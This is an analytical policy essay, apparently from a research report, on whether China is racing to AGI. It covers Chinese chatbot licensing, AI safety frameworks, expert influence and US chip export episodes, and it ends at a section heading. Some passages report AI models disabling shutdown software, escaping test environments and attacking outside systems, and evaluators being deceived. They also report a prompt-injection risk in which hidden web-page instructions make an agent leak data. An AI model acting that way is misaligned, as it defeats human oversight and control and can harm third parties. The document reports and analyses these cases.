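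Zhipu also attended the talks on foreign access, which covered closed and downloadable models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who can invest in start-ups.

By November, companies had begun to restrict their new models more. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, the internal settings users need to run a model themselves. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. These changes followed the commerce ministry's draft ban, which could also limit overseas use of "world-leading" language models, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*.

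A country racing to AGI would want such secrecy, but so would one that only feared losing valuable technology. Officials grew much more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 for download, which is hard to reconcile with a secret national programme. If Beijing starts to withhold models that are no use for hacking, the case that China is racing to AGI will be stronger.

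### American policy or American capability?

The alarm over Mythos was mainly a reaction to what American companies could do. Chinese officials had reason to worry about a system that could find flaws in their networks, regardless of how many chips Washington let them buy. Tang's letter also focuses on American capability. He notes that foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million chips and suspects the clusters are really meant to let models train themselves. He doesn't mention the chip controls or the US blacklisting of Zhipu in January 2025.

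American policy had some influence too. Washington's order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos for everyone for a time, because the company could not check users' nationality. A month later, Tang wrote, probably with that order in mind, that a few people's rules should not be able to take frontier AI away at any moment. The Chinese talks on limiting foreign access began at about the same time, so officials may have been copying Washington. But Tan sees the possible limits as a logical extension of Beijing's existing strategy, and the travel restrictions came before the American order. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States.

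China's own progress is another cause, since it had little to hide when its models were far behind. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity company TeamT5, says that Beijing increasingly treats the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets because they are reportedly catching up with those of American models.

Hostility from American companies may also affect the people who build Chinese models. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote in September 2026 that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He said he kept working because other companies would build such systems even if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) reports overwhelming support for the post in Chinese technology forums.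 She thinks Chinese engineers once felt they had much in common with Americans in their field, but are coming to see those Americans as driven by hostility to China. However, people who comment on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and Liu's first reason for continuing was competition between companies.

Most of China's response to Mythos belongs to the baseline drive, since Anthropic would probably have built the model whatever Washington's policy towards China was. The rest is a reaction to lead-seeking, because the US government also tries to speed up American AI. A White House spokeswoman said in August that the administration was "doubling down on innovation to widen the gap". Selling China more chips would not have removed the threat its officials saw in Mythos, though slower progress at American laboratories might have delayed it.

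## Do China's controls on chatbots show that speed comes second?

Chinese officials want the country's companies to match the best American models, but they also make those companies get permission before releasing a chatbot to the public. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic says that a racing government would not do this, and describes China as "speed-walking with a leash". The main example is Baidu, which waited months in 2023 to open its ERNIE chatbot to everyone. The argument is that if Beijing will delay its own companies for political control, it cannot be putting speed above everything else.

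### What a company must do before launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out banned content, such as material that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any general chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the CAC may take down services that have not completed the filing, so it works much like a licence.

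A standards committee linked to the CAC set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). It lists 31 risks, from subversion to breaches of business secrets, and companies have to check both their training data and their model's answers:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items, checked by hand | 98% acceptable |
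| Answers to questions covering all the risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to talk about China. The test's questions have to cover subjects such as the country's political system and history.

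The company sends its results to a local office of the CAC, and officials test the model themselves before they approve it. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. An app that connects to an approved model only has to register locally, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

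Other duties continue after launch. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC issued them with four ministries and agencies of the State Council. Providers may not design these services to replace real relationships or make users dependent on them. They also may not give records of users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). These rules restrict certain products but don't limit how capable a model can be.

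### ERNIE's wait

Baidu presented ERNIE on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that people widely saw it as a response to ChatGPT. The CAC published draft rules less than four weeks later, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened ERNIE to everyone on 31 August, 168 days after the presentation but only 16 days after the rules took effect. Officials may have begun to examine ERNIE before the rules took effect, but Baidu seems to have spent most of the 168 days waiting for the government to decide the rules.

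Baidu kept developing the model in the meantime and announced a new version, ERNIE 3.5, in June. Its Chinese competitors also had to wait, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The delay therefore did little to weaken Baidu's position in its home market, though the company lost some revenue and the feedback millions of ordinary users would have given.

Approval has since become faster, at least in Beijing, where the city government says it has cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC announced only in July 2026 that the Chinese version had completed filing. Apple also had to find a Chinese partner during a trade war, so the rules probably explain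 only part of the delay.

A company can start training its next model while it waits for approval, so a two-month review delays its income by two months but may not delay its research.

### Does censorship make the models worse?

Nobody appears to have published a full estimate of how much the content rules reduce Chinese models' performance, but two American companies have measured parts of the effect. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics it had identified as censored. The new version did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that censorship was not holding back R1's reasoning much, although retraining might not have repaired any damage the censorship had done.

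In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary cases, but in 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had accidentally caused the increase, but did not prove it. Even if CrowdStrike is right, the overall effect on R1's usefulness would be small, because few programmers mention Tibet in their requests.

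### The exemption for research

The interim measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model of any size and use it to write code or run experiments without asking the CAC. Zhipu could pursue much of its plan for self-improving AI under this exemption. A government racing to superintelligence would care more about such internal work than about when the public could use a chatbot, so the filing rules are very weak evidence of whether China is in such a race.

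The exemption is less complete in practice, because most laboratories intend to sell what they build. They choose training data and adjust their models with the rules for public services in mind. The Jamestown Foundation reports that political controls can remain in a Chinese model after a foreign developer adapts it, and that some companies have tried and failed to remove the bias. The rules affect how research models answer political questions, but there is no sign that they have led laboratories to train smaller models.

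### What Beijing gave up in 2023

The government softened the measures considerably before it adopted them. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April draft, which makes a comparison possible:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public |
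| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its accuracy | Providers must take steps to improve it |
| Banned content | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct the model and report the problem; no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own |
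| Politics | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold them; also bans harming the nation's image |

The change on research may be smaller than it looks, because the final version removed an ambiguity in the draft. The draft's English translation applies the rules to research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only development for services offered to the public.

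According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles against the strictest provisions, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Regulators then dropped demands that no chatbot could meet, since all chatbots sometimes make things up. They kept the political demands, which companies could meet by filtering data and answers. This suggests that officials would accept imperfect control rather than shut down the industry, but would not give up political control to help it grow faster.

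The Carnegie Endowment attributes the softening to the shock of ChatGPT, a weak economy and fear of what the American chip controls would do. In its view, Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. Between 2020 and 2022, when the Party thought China had largely caught up in AI, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the payments company Ant from listing on the stock market. If this is right, American pressure can make Beijing care more about speed and less about control. But ChatGPT and the weak economy would have pushed it in the same direction without any chip controls.

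The cycle fits later events less well. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, regulators added the rules on labelling and human-like services. In a campaign that began in April 2026, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents in three months. Yet approvals sped up over the same period, and in November 2026 the National Data Administration proposed letting AI companies reduce or avoid liability for harmful output if they had taken reasonable precautions.

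### More approvals and no AI law

The Cyberspace Administration of China approved 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It approved 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 in March and April. DeepSeek and ERNIE were among the approved services by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

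Approvals may have risen because more companies applied and had learned what the CAC wanted, rather than because the tests became easier. The lists also leave out companies that failed or gave up. But regulators who wanted to hold the industry back would hardly have approved seven times as many services in 2025 as in the last months of 2023. Local officials even treat approvals as an achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government boasts in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city has 30 per cent of the country's registered models.

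A comprehensive AI law has made much less progress. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft, but its plan for 2025 did not. Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the national legislature promised only further research on the subject. In its plan that May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation but did not include an AI law among the 14 bills it intended to submit, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). A vice minister of justice also listed this legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In November the State Council's planning agency repeated the promise to speed up the legislation, but there was still no law.

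Some Chinese lawyers defend the delay as a way to protect innovation. In People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, calls trying to write perfect rules for a young technology "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues that lawmakers should first remove barriers to AI development. But the delay is weak evidence that Beijing puts speed first, because the CAC already has the powers it needs over chatbots. A general law might even restrict the CAC by giving companies firmer rights.

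### Two aims that seldom conflict

Beijing may care intensely about both political control and technological progress. VandeHei describes Chinese officials as wanting AI in every part of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. In their view, control makes wide adoption safe. The two goals also conflict less with chatbots than with social media. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a post can reach millions.

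When two aims rarely conflict, it is hard to tell from a government's choices which one it values more. Suppose officials think that reviewing a chatbot adds 10 points of political safety, and that each month of delay loses 2 points. They will accept a two-month review, which loses 4. They would also accept it if each month lost 4 points, because the total would still be only 8. An outsider who sees the review can infer only that officials value a month at less than 5 points. If they accepted a year-long review, the outsider could infer that they value a month at less than 1 point.

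Mythos, a foreign model, was a harder test of whether China puts control before speed, because Chinese officials saw it as a threat to their own networks. Mint reported that they responded by pressing companies to match it. But they could not have stopped Mythos, so they did not have to choose between control and progress at home.

### What would reveal the order of priorities?

The clearest evidence that speed comes second would be a government order to stop a large training run for political or safety reasons. The laboratory would need the chips and money to finish, and officials would need to know that stopping would leave China further behind. The order would be weaker evidence if officials let another company do the same work, because it would then punish one laboratory without slowing the country down.

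No such case is publicly known in China. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the government could keep an order secret and a lab might abandon a project after a private warning. Officials have also had few formal occasions to intervene, since companies don't have to file anything with the government before training a model.

The nearest known case is DeepSeek's planned R2 model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but that technical problems during training forced it back to Nvidia's and delayed the model. If the report is accurate, the push for self-reliance slowed one of China's best laboratories, though officials may have expected the Huawei chips to work. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a simpler cause, that DeepSeek did not have enough advanced chips. Beijing's later limits on imports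 of Nvidia's H200 are better evidence that it deliberately put self-reliance ahead of speed, but neither case involves control over what chatbots say.

Chinese regulators may soon have more opportunities to intervene during development. In November 2026 the planning agency said it was preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to operation, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. The agency also promised companies transition periods and room to experiment. If the final standards let officials halt training, their decisions about DeepSeek's or Zhipu's largest models would reveal far more about their priorities than ERNIE's wait did.

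## Could Chinese concern about AI safety restrain a race?

Chinese officials would be more likely to halt a large training run if experts they trusted told them it was dangerous. Some Chinese scientists have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, meaning that a system could act against its operators' wishes without their being able to stop it. Similar warnings now appear in official documents and, since 2026, in rules for companies. But there is no public case of such warnings leading the government or a laboratory to give up training a more capable model.

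### Who worries about losing control?

The best-known Chinese scientists to have warned about the dangers of AI include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Since October 2023 they have met Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

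Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. It named 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that the volume had more than doubled in a year. Chinese scientists also publish more about AI in general, so these counts don't show whether safety research is keeping up with work on capabilities.

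The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks, which sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, developers may release green-zone models with routine monitoring but need stronger safeguards for yellow-zone models. They should suspend development or release of red-zone models.

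The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and put none of them in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people, but none had reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks. Import AI, an American newsletter, noted that the findings resembled those of Western researchers. A developer that followed the framework would have to stop work on a model that crossed a red line, but the framework is voluntary.

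In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its leading figures include Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. ChinaTalk adds that it began as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, without its own budget or staff.

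Independent groups have even fewer resources. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent Chinese safety work has "basically no money". Most people who want to work on AI safety full-time in China need one of a few posts in state-backed institutions, where safety competes with other aims. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, also builds its own family of language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has argued for a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate. This would justify slowing capability work if safety fell behind, but Zhou is not asking China to stop at today's level.

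### What the government has written

The most important official document on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee that wrote the tests for chatbots, drafts it under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, the CAC. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024:

| Version | What the drafters wrote about control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 2024 | AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from people |
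| 2.0, 2025 | Preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0, 2026 | Separate treatment of AI agents and robots; models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown |

China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) shows that the drafters were concerned about AI seizing control from the first version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the second version about loss of control and misuse of open-source models. In the third version, according to an analysis on the Korean news site OhmyNews, the drafters discuss real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for dangerous operations.

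The framework covers much more than loss of control. OhmyNews notes that it also lists threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and pressure on climate targets. The framework even counts other countries' export controls as an inherent AI safety risk, because they can cut off supplies. An official could therefore cite the same document to argue for better shutdown controls or for more Chinese chips.

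China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do about safety. Because 安全 means both safety and security, a ministry can spend more on AI 安全 without spending more on keeping advanced models under control.

### When has expert advice changed a decision?

Some experts speak to the leadership directly. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, where Xi called the technology's risks "unprecedented". But the Party did not publish the lecture, and Xi may well have prepared his speech before hearing it. A year later, Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that groups within China had raised such risks and drawn some interest from the leaders, who had not yet made up their minds. The unofficial talks behind the 2024 statement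 on nuclear weapons are a better example of influence, but China gave up little by making that statement.

Experts have had more visible success in writing standards. Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents that proposes eight new standards and includes ways to limit an agent's autonomy and intervene in its work. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first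 in the world.

China's rules for AI agents are the clearest case of a concern shared by safety researchers becoming an obligation for companies, but experts' warnings were not the only cause. Early in 2026 many Chinese people installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the Chinese slang for running the program. After that, officials would probably have wanted rules for agents even if nobody had warned them about losing control of superintelligence.

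Experts who advise Chinese ministries don't always ask for more caution. In the best-documented case, Chinese scholars and companies persuaded regulators in 2023 to loosen the draft rules for chatbots. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranks loss of control of AGI as only a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

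Concern about safety could also restrain a race if Chinese developers acted on it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and disclose more about their safety practices. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. The commitments carry no penalties, so the best way to judge them is by what the companies did afterwards.

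### What do laboratories test and publish?

Chinese companies publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main findings:

| Safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
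| Published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Published result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The first row includes the second. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model, and it gave no comparable figures for American companies. The count also goes back to 2021, before most laboratories anywhere published such tests, so 3.6 per cent may understate current practice.

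More usefully, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) put two other American companies, Meta and xAI, in the same lower tier as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

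Chinese companies may test more than they publish. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT runs safety assessments for which companies can register. But outsiders can do little to check private tests, and Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many Chinese laboratories have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Even companies that want to be open have to follow the state's rules on disclosure. Zhipu once kept a public list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but removed it and now says it will report future findings through state databases.

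In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published an unusual independent assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, according to Geo News (*DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). But when researchers warned it of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, and it still did so in 2 per cent when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access, so a Chinese group can evidently criticise a leading domestic model in public.

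The leading American companies are more open about AI's dangers than Chinese ones, but their published evaluations do not show that they are more willing to give up a lead. They also spend far more than Chinese companies on developing advanced AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Is caution cheap when one is behind?

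Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article republished by Mint) that an existential threat seemed distant. In the same article, Zilan Qian, then at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that American researchers may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, says that Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but that they have so little compute that they think the point where progress could escape human control is far off. He asks why they would agree to slow down if they don't think a crisis is close.

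Sceptics can argue that Chinese caution has not yet required any sacrifice. A laboratory that cannot build a dangerous model gives up nothing by promising not to release one. A country that is behind may also gain if its warnings persuade the leading country to wait.

This objection is right about promises, but safety work itself can hurt a follower more than a leader. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead of another, and a thorough safety test takes two months. If only the leader runs the test, it stays two months ahead, but if only the follower does, it falls six months behind and may lose customers who would have accepted a four-month lag. A company in second place therefore has good reason to praise safety tests without running them.

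Supporters of engagement with China reply that its officials also warn about losing control of AI when writing for Chinese readers. Foreigners are certainly one audience for China's AI safety governance frameworks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the frameworks carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023 to promote China's approach abroad. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the third version the day after it came out, when asked about American warnings.

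But some Chinese officials and scientists probably mean what they write, because propaganda cannot explain all of it. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's own website that the second framework aimed to protect "the long-term survival of humanity", as China Daily reported. The May 2026 policy gives Chinese developers work to do. CAICT's low ranking of AGI risk is also hard to explain as propaganda, because someone trying to impress foreign safety experts would be unlikely to tell them that their main fear could wait.

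Sincere concern can still be too weak to stop a laboratory, as Zhipu's plans show. Tang Jie has promised both self-improving models and what he calls "extreme safety governance", which includes the roughly ten billion yuan for research on how models reach decisions. That research could help engineers catch a deceptive model, but it could also help them build better models. Zhipu might even respect the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement simply by approving each experiment. Its promise would be stronger if Zhipu named a test result that would make it stop.

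There is some evidence that Chinese companies become more careful as their models become more dangerous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot limited its model's cyber abilities. But Moonshot did so only after the draft export ban, and neither company is known to have stopped training. Sheehan suggests in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the regulator could add cyberattacks to the tests it already requires for political content, but such tests would mainly delay releases.

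An accident might change the government's mind faster than experts could. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing treats the release of open models, though Beijing might also hide the incident.

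### Does American pressure weaken or help Chinese safety advocates?

No published study measures how American pressure affects the influence of Chinese safety experts, but there are reasons to think it weakens their influence. The conference participant in Shanghai who complained that America's AI Action Plan made it hard to argue for guardrails described this effect. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the language of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". If a rival government says it wants dominance, a Chinese official who proposes a pause can look as if he wants to surrender.

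In March 2025 Washington also penalised the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to organise the 2024 dialogue on red lines, by adding it to the Entity List. The academy trains AI models too, so Washington had other reasons to list it. The listing does not forbid the academy's scientists to talk to American colleagues, but it may make both more wary of working together.

American pressure has not stopped the Chinese safety field from growing. All three frameworks, the company commitments and CnAISDA came after the chip controls of October 2022, but they also came after ChatGPT, which is probably a bigger reason for the interest. The field might have grown faster without the pressure, but its lack of money has mainly domestic causes. A 2016 Chinese law on foreign non-profit organisations made it much harder for Chinese groups to get money from abroad, and Chinese charities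 usually support causes that the state already approves.

The controls could also help safety advocates by keeping China behind, so that Chinese regulators can learn from American accidents before their own companies build equally capable systems. On 1 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. But The Standard reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. China's lag may therefore not give its regulators much time.

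But being behind also makes the danger seem remote and gives companies a reason to hurry. If tighter controls doubled the lag, Chinese laboratories might reach dangerous capabilities later but worry about them less in the meantime. If American pressure weakened the case for caution and the laboratories worked harder as a result, that extra effort would count towards the reaction effect.

A researcher could measure how American policy affects safety proposals in China by interviewing Chinese officials and safety experts before and after a policy change, and asking which proposals they had dropped or found easier to make. Counting safety documents would be less useful, because a new restriction often coincides with a new American model or accident, which could also change the count.

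Americans often say that a larger lead would let them slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If Chinese laboratories take the danger seriously only once they have nearly caught up, and American laboratories feel able to slow down only once they are far ahead, no size of lead will make both cautious.

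## What has China done when the United States eased off or talked of slowing down?

Since 2025 the United States has relaxed some of its chip controls, American AI executives have called for slower development, and the two governments have started to talk about AI accidents. These episodes partly test the spiral and deterrence models. If the spiral model is right, China would respond to American restraint with some of its own, perhaps late and on a small scale. Under the deterrence model, it would accept any American concessions without making any in return.

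### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US chip rules of October 2023. By Nvidia's specifications it calculates less than a sixth as fast as the H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it. In August the administration agreed to speed up the export licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025), an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

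Beijing did not welcome the H20's return. On 31 July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "back doors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. In August officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when many customers were stocking up ahead of a ban, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

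The July reversal was a small concession because it put Chinese companies back where they had been in March, with a new charge added. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" and that the H20 was not even Nvidia's third-best chip. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that this contributed to their campaign against the H20.

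The United States loosened its export limits further in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 computes more than six times as fast as the H20, though Nvidia already had better chips. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers were blocking H200s, and then that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mainly for three large internet companies. Few seem to have arrived. Testimony in July 2026 described exports as "minimal", and in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

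The low H200 sales do not show that Chinese laboratories had stopped wanting compute. Beijing was one obstacle, but American licences also required independent testing of the chips and capped shipments to China at half of Nvidia's American sales of the same product. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which made the H200 less attractive. And Bessent has a reason to stress the lack of orders, since it makes his government's decision to allow sales look harmless.

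### Why would Beijing turn down chips?

Smith and Burack think Xi would be separating the two countries' technology industries whatever Washington decided. They cite Made in China 2025 and the more than $150 billion China has spent on its chip industry since 2014. Both support the view that China would seek some self-sufficiency in any case. But the orders they cite to replace American chips date from 2020 and later. Before 2023, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia, and Beijing did little to stop them.

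The baseline drive could still explain the delay. A government that wants to protect an infant industry gains little by barring imports before the industry has something to sell, and Huawei's AI chips only recently became a usable substitute for many purposes.

Distrust is another explanation. Washington had banned the H20 and then restored it within about three months, so a company that built its systems around the chip could expect to lose it again. Companies that feared this had a reason to stockpile H20s, as they did before the April ban. Officials had more reason to send the orders to Huawei, because a stockpile eventually runs out and sales can help a domestic supplier improve.

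Distrust alone does not seem to be enough to make China reject American products. In May 2025 the United States suspended sales of engines for the C919 airliner, then restored them in July, the same month it restored sales of the H20 chip. China rejected the H20, for which it had an alternative, but kept buying the engines because it had no engine of its own ready to replace them.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. If it had rushed to buy the H20, Washington would have had less reason to offer anything better. Smith and Burack say that while Beijing barred the H20, it did not rule out the B30A, a much stronger chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China and that Chinese firms could not yet match. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing rationed it rather than refusing it. Beijing's response to an offer of Nvidia's best chips would help distinguish between the explanations. It would accept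 if it was bargaining, but keep its limits if it wanted independence above all.

There is no sign that China reduced its chip effort after either relaxation, although a simple version of Jervis's spiral model would predict that it would. His deterrence model also fails to fit what happened if the race is for the best AI models, because Beijing put self-sufficiency in chips ahead of speed when it rationed the H200.

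Earlier pressure may also have a lasting effect, if China responds to the highest level of American lead-seeking it has ever faced rather than the current level. In the invented figures used earlier, a "mostly reactive" China that behaved this way would stay at 100 units of effort after the United States halved its lead-seeking, instead of falling to 60. A "mostly self-driven" China that responded only to current policy would fall to 90. An observer who looked only at what China did after the concession would mistake each for the other.

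### The American proposal to slow down

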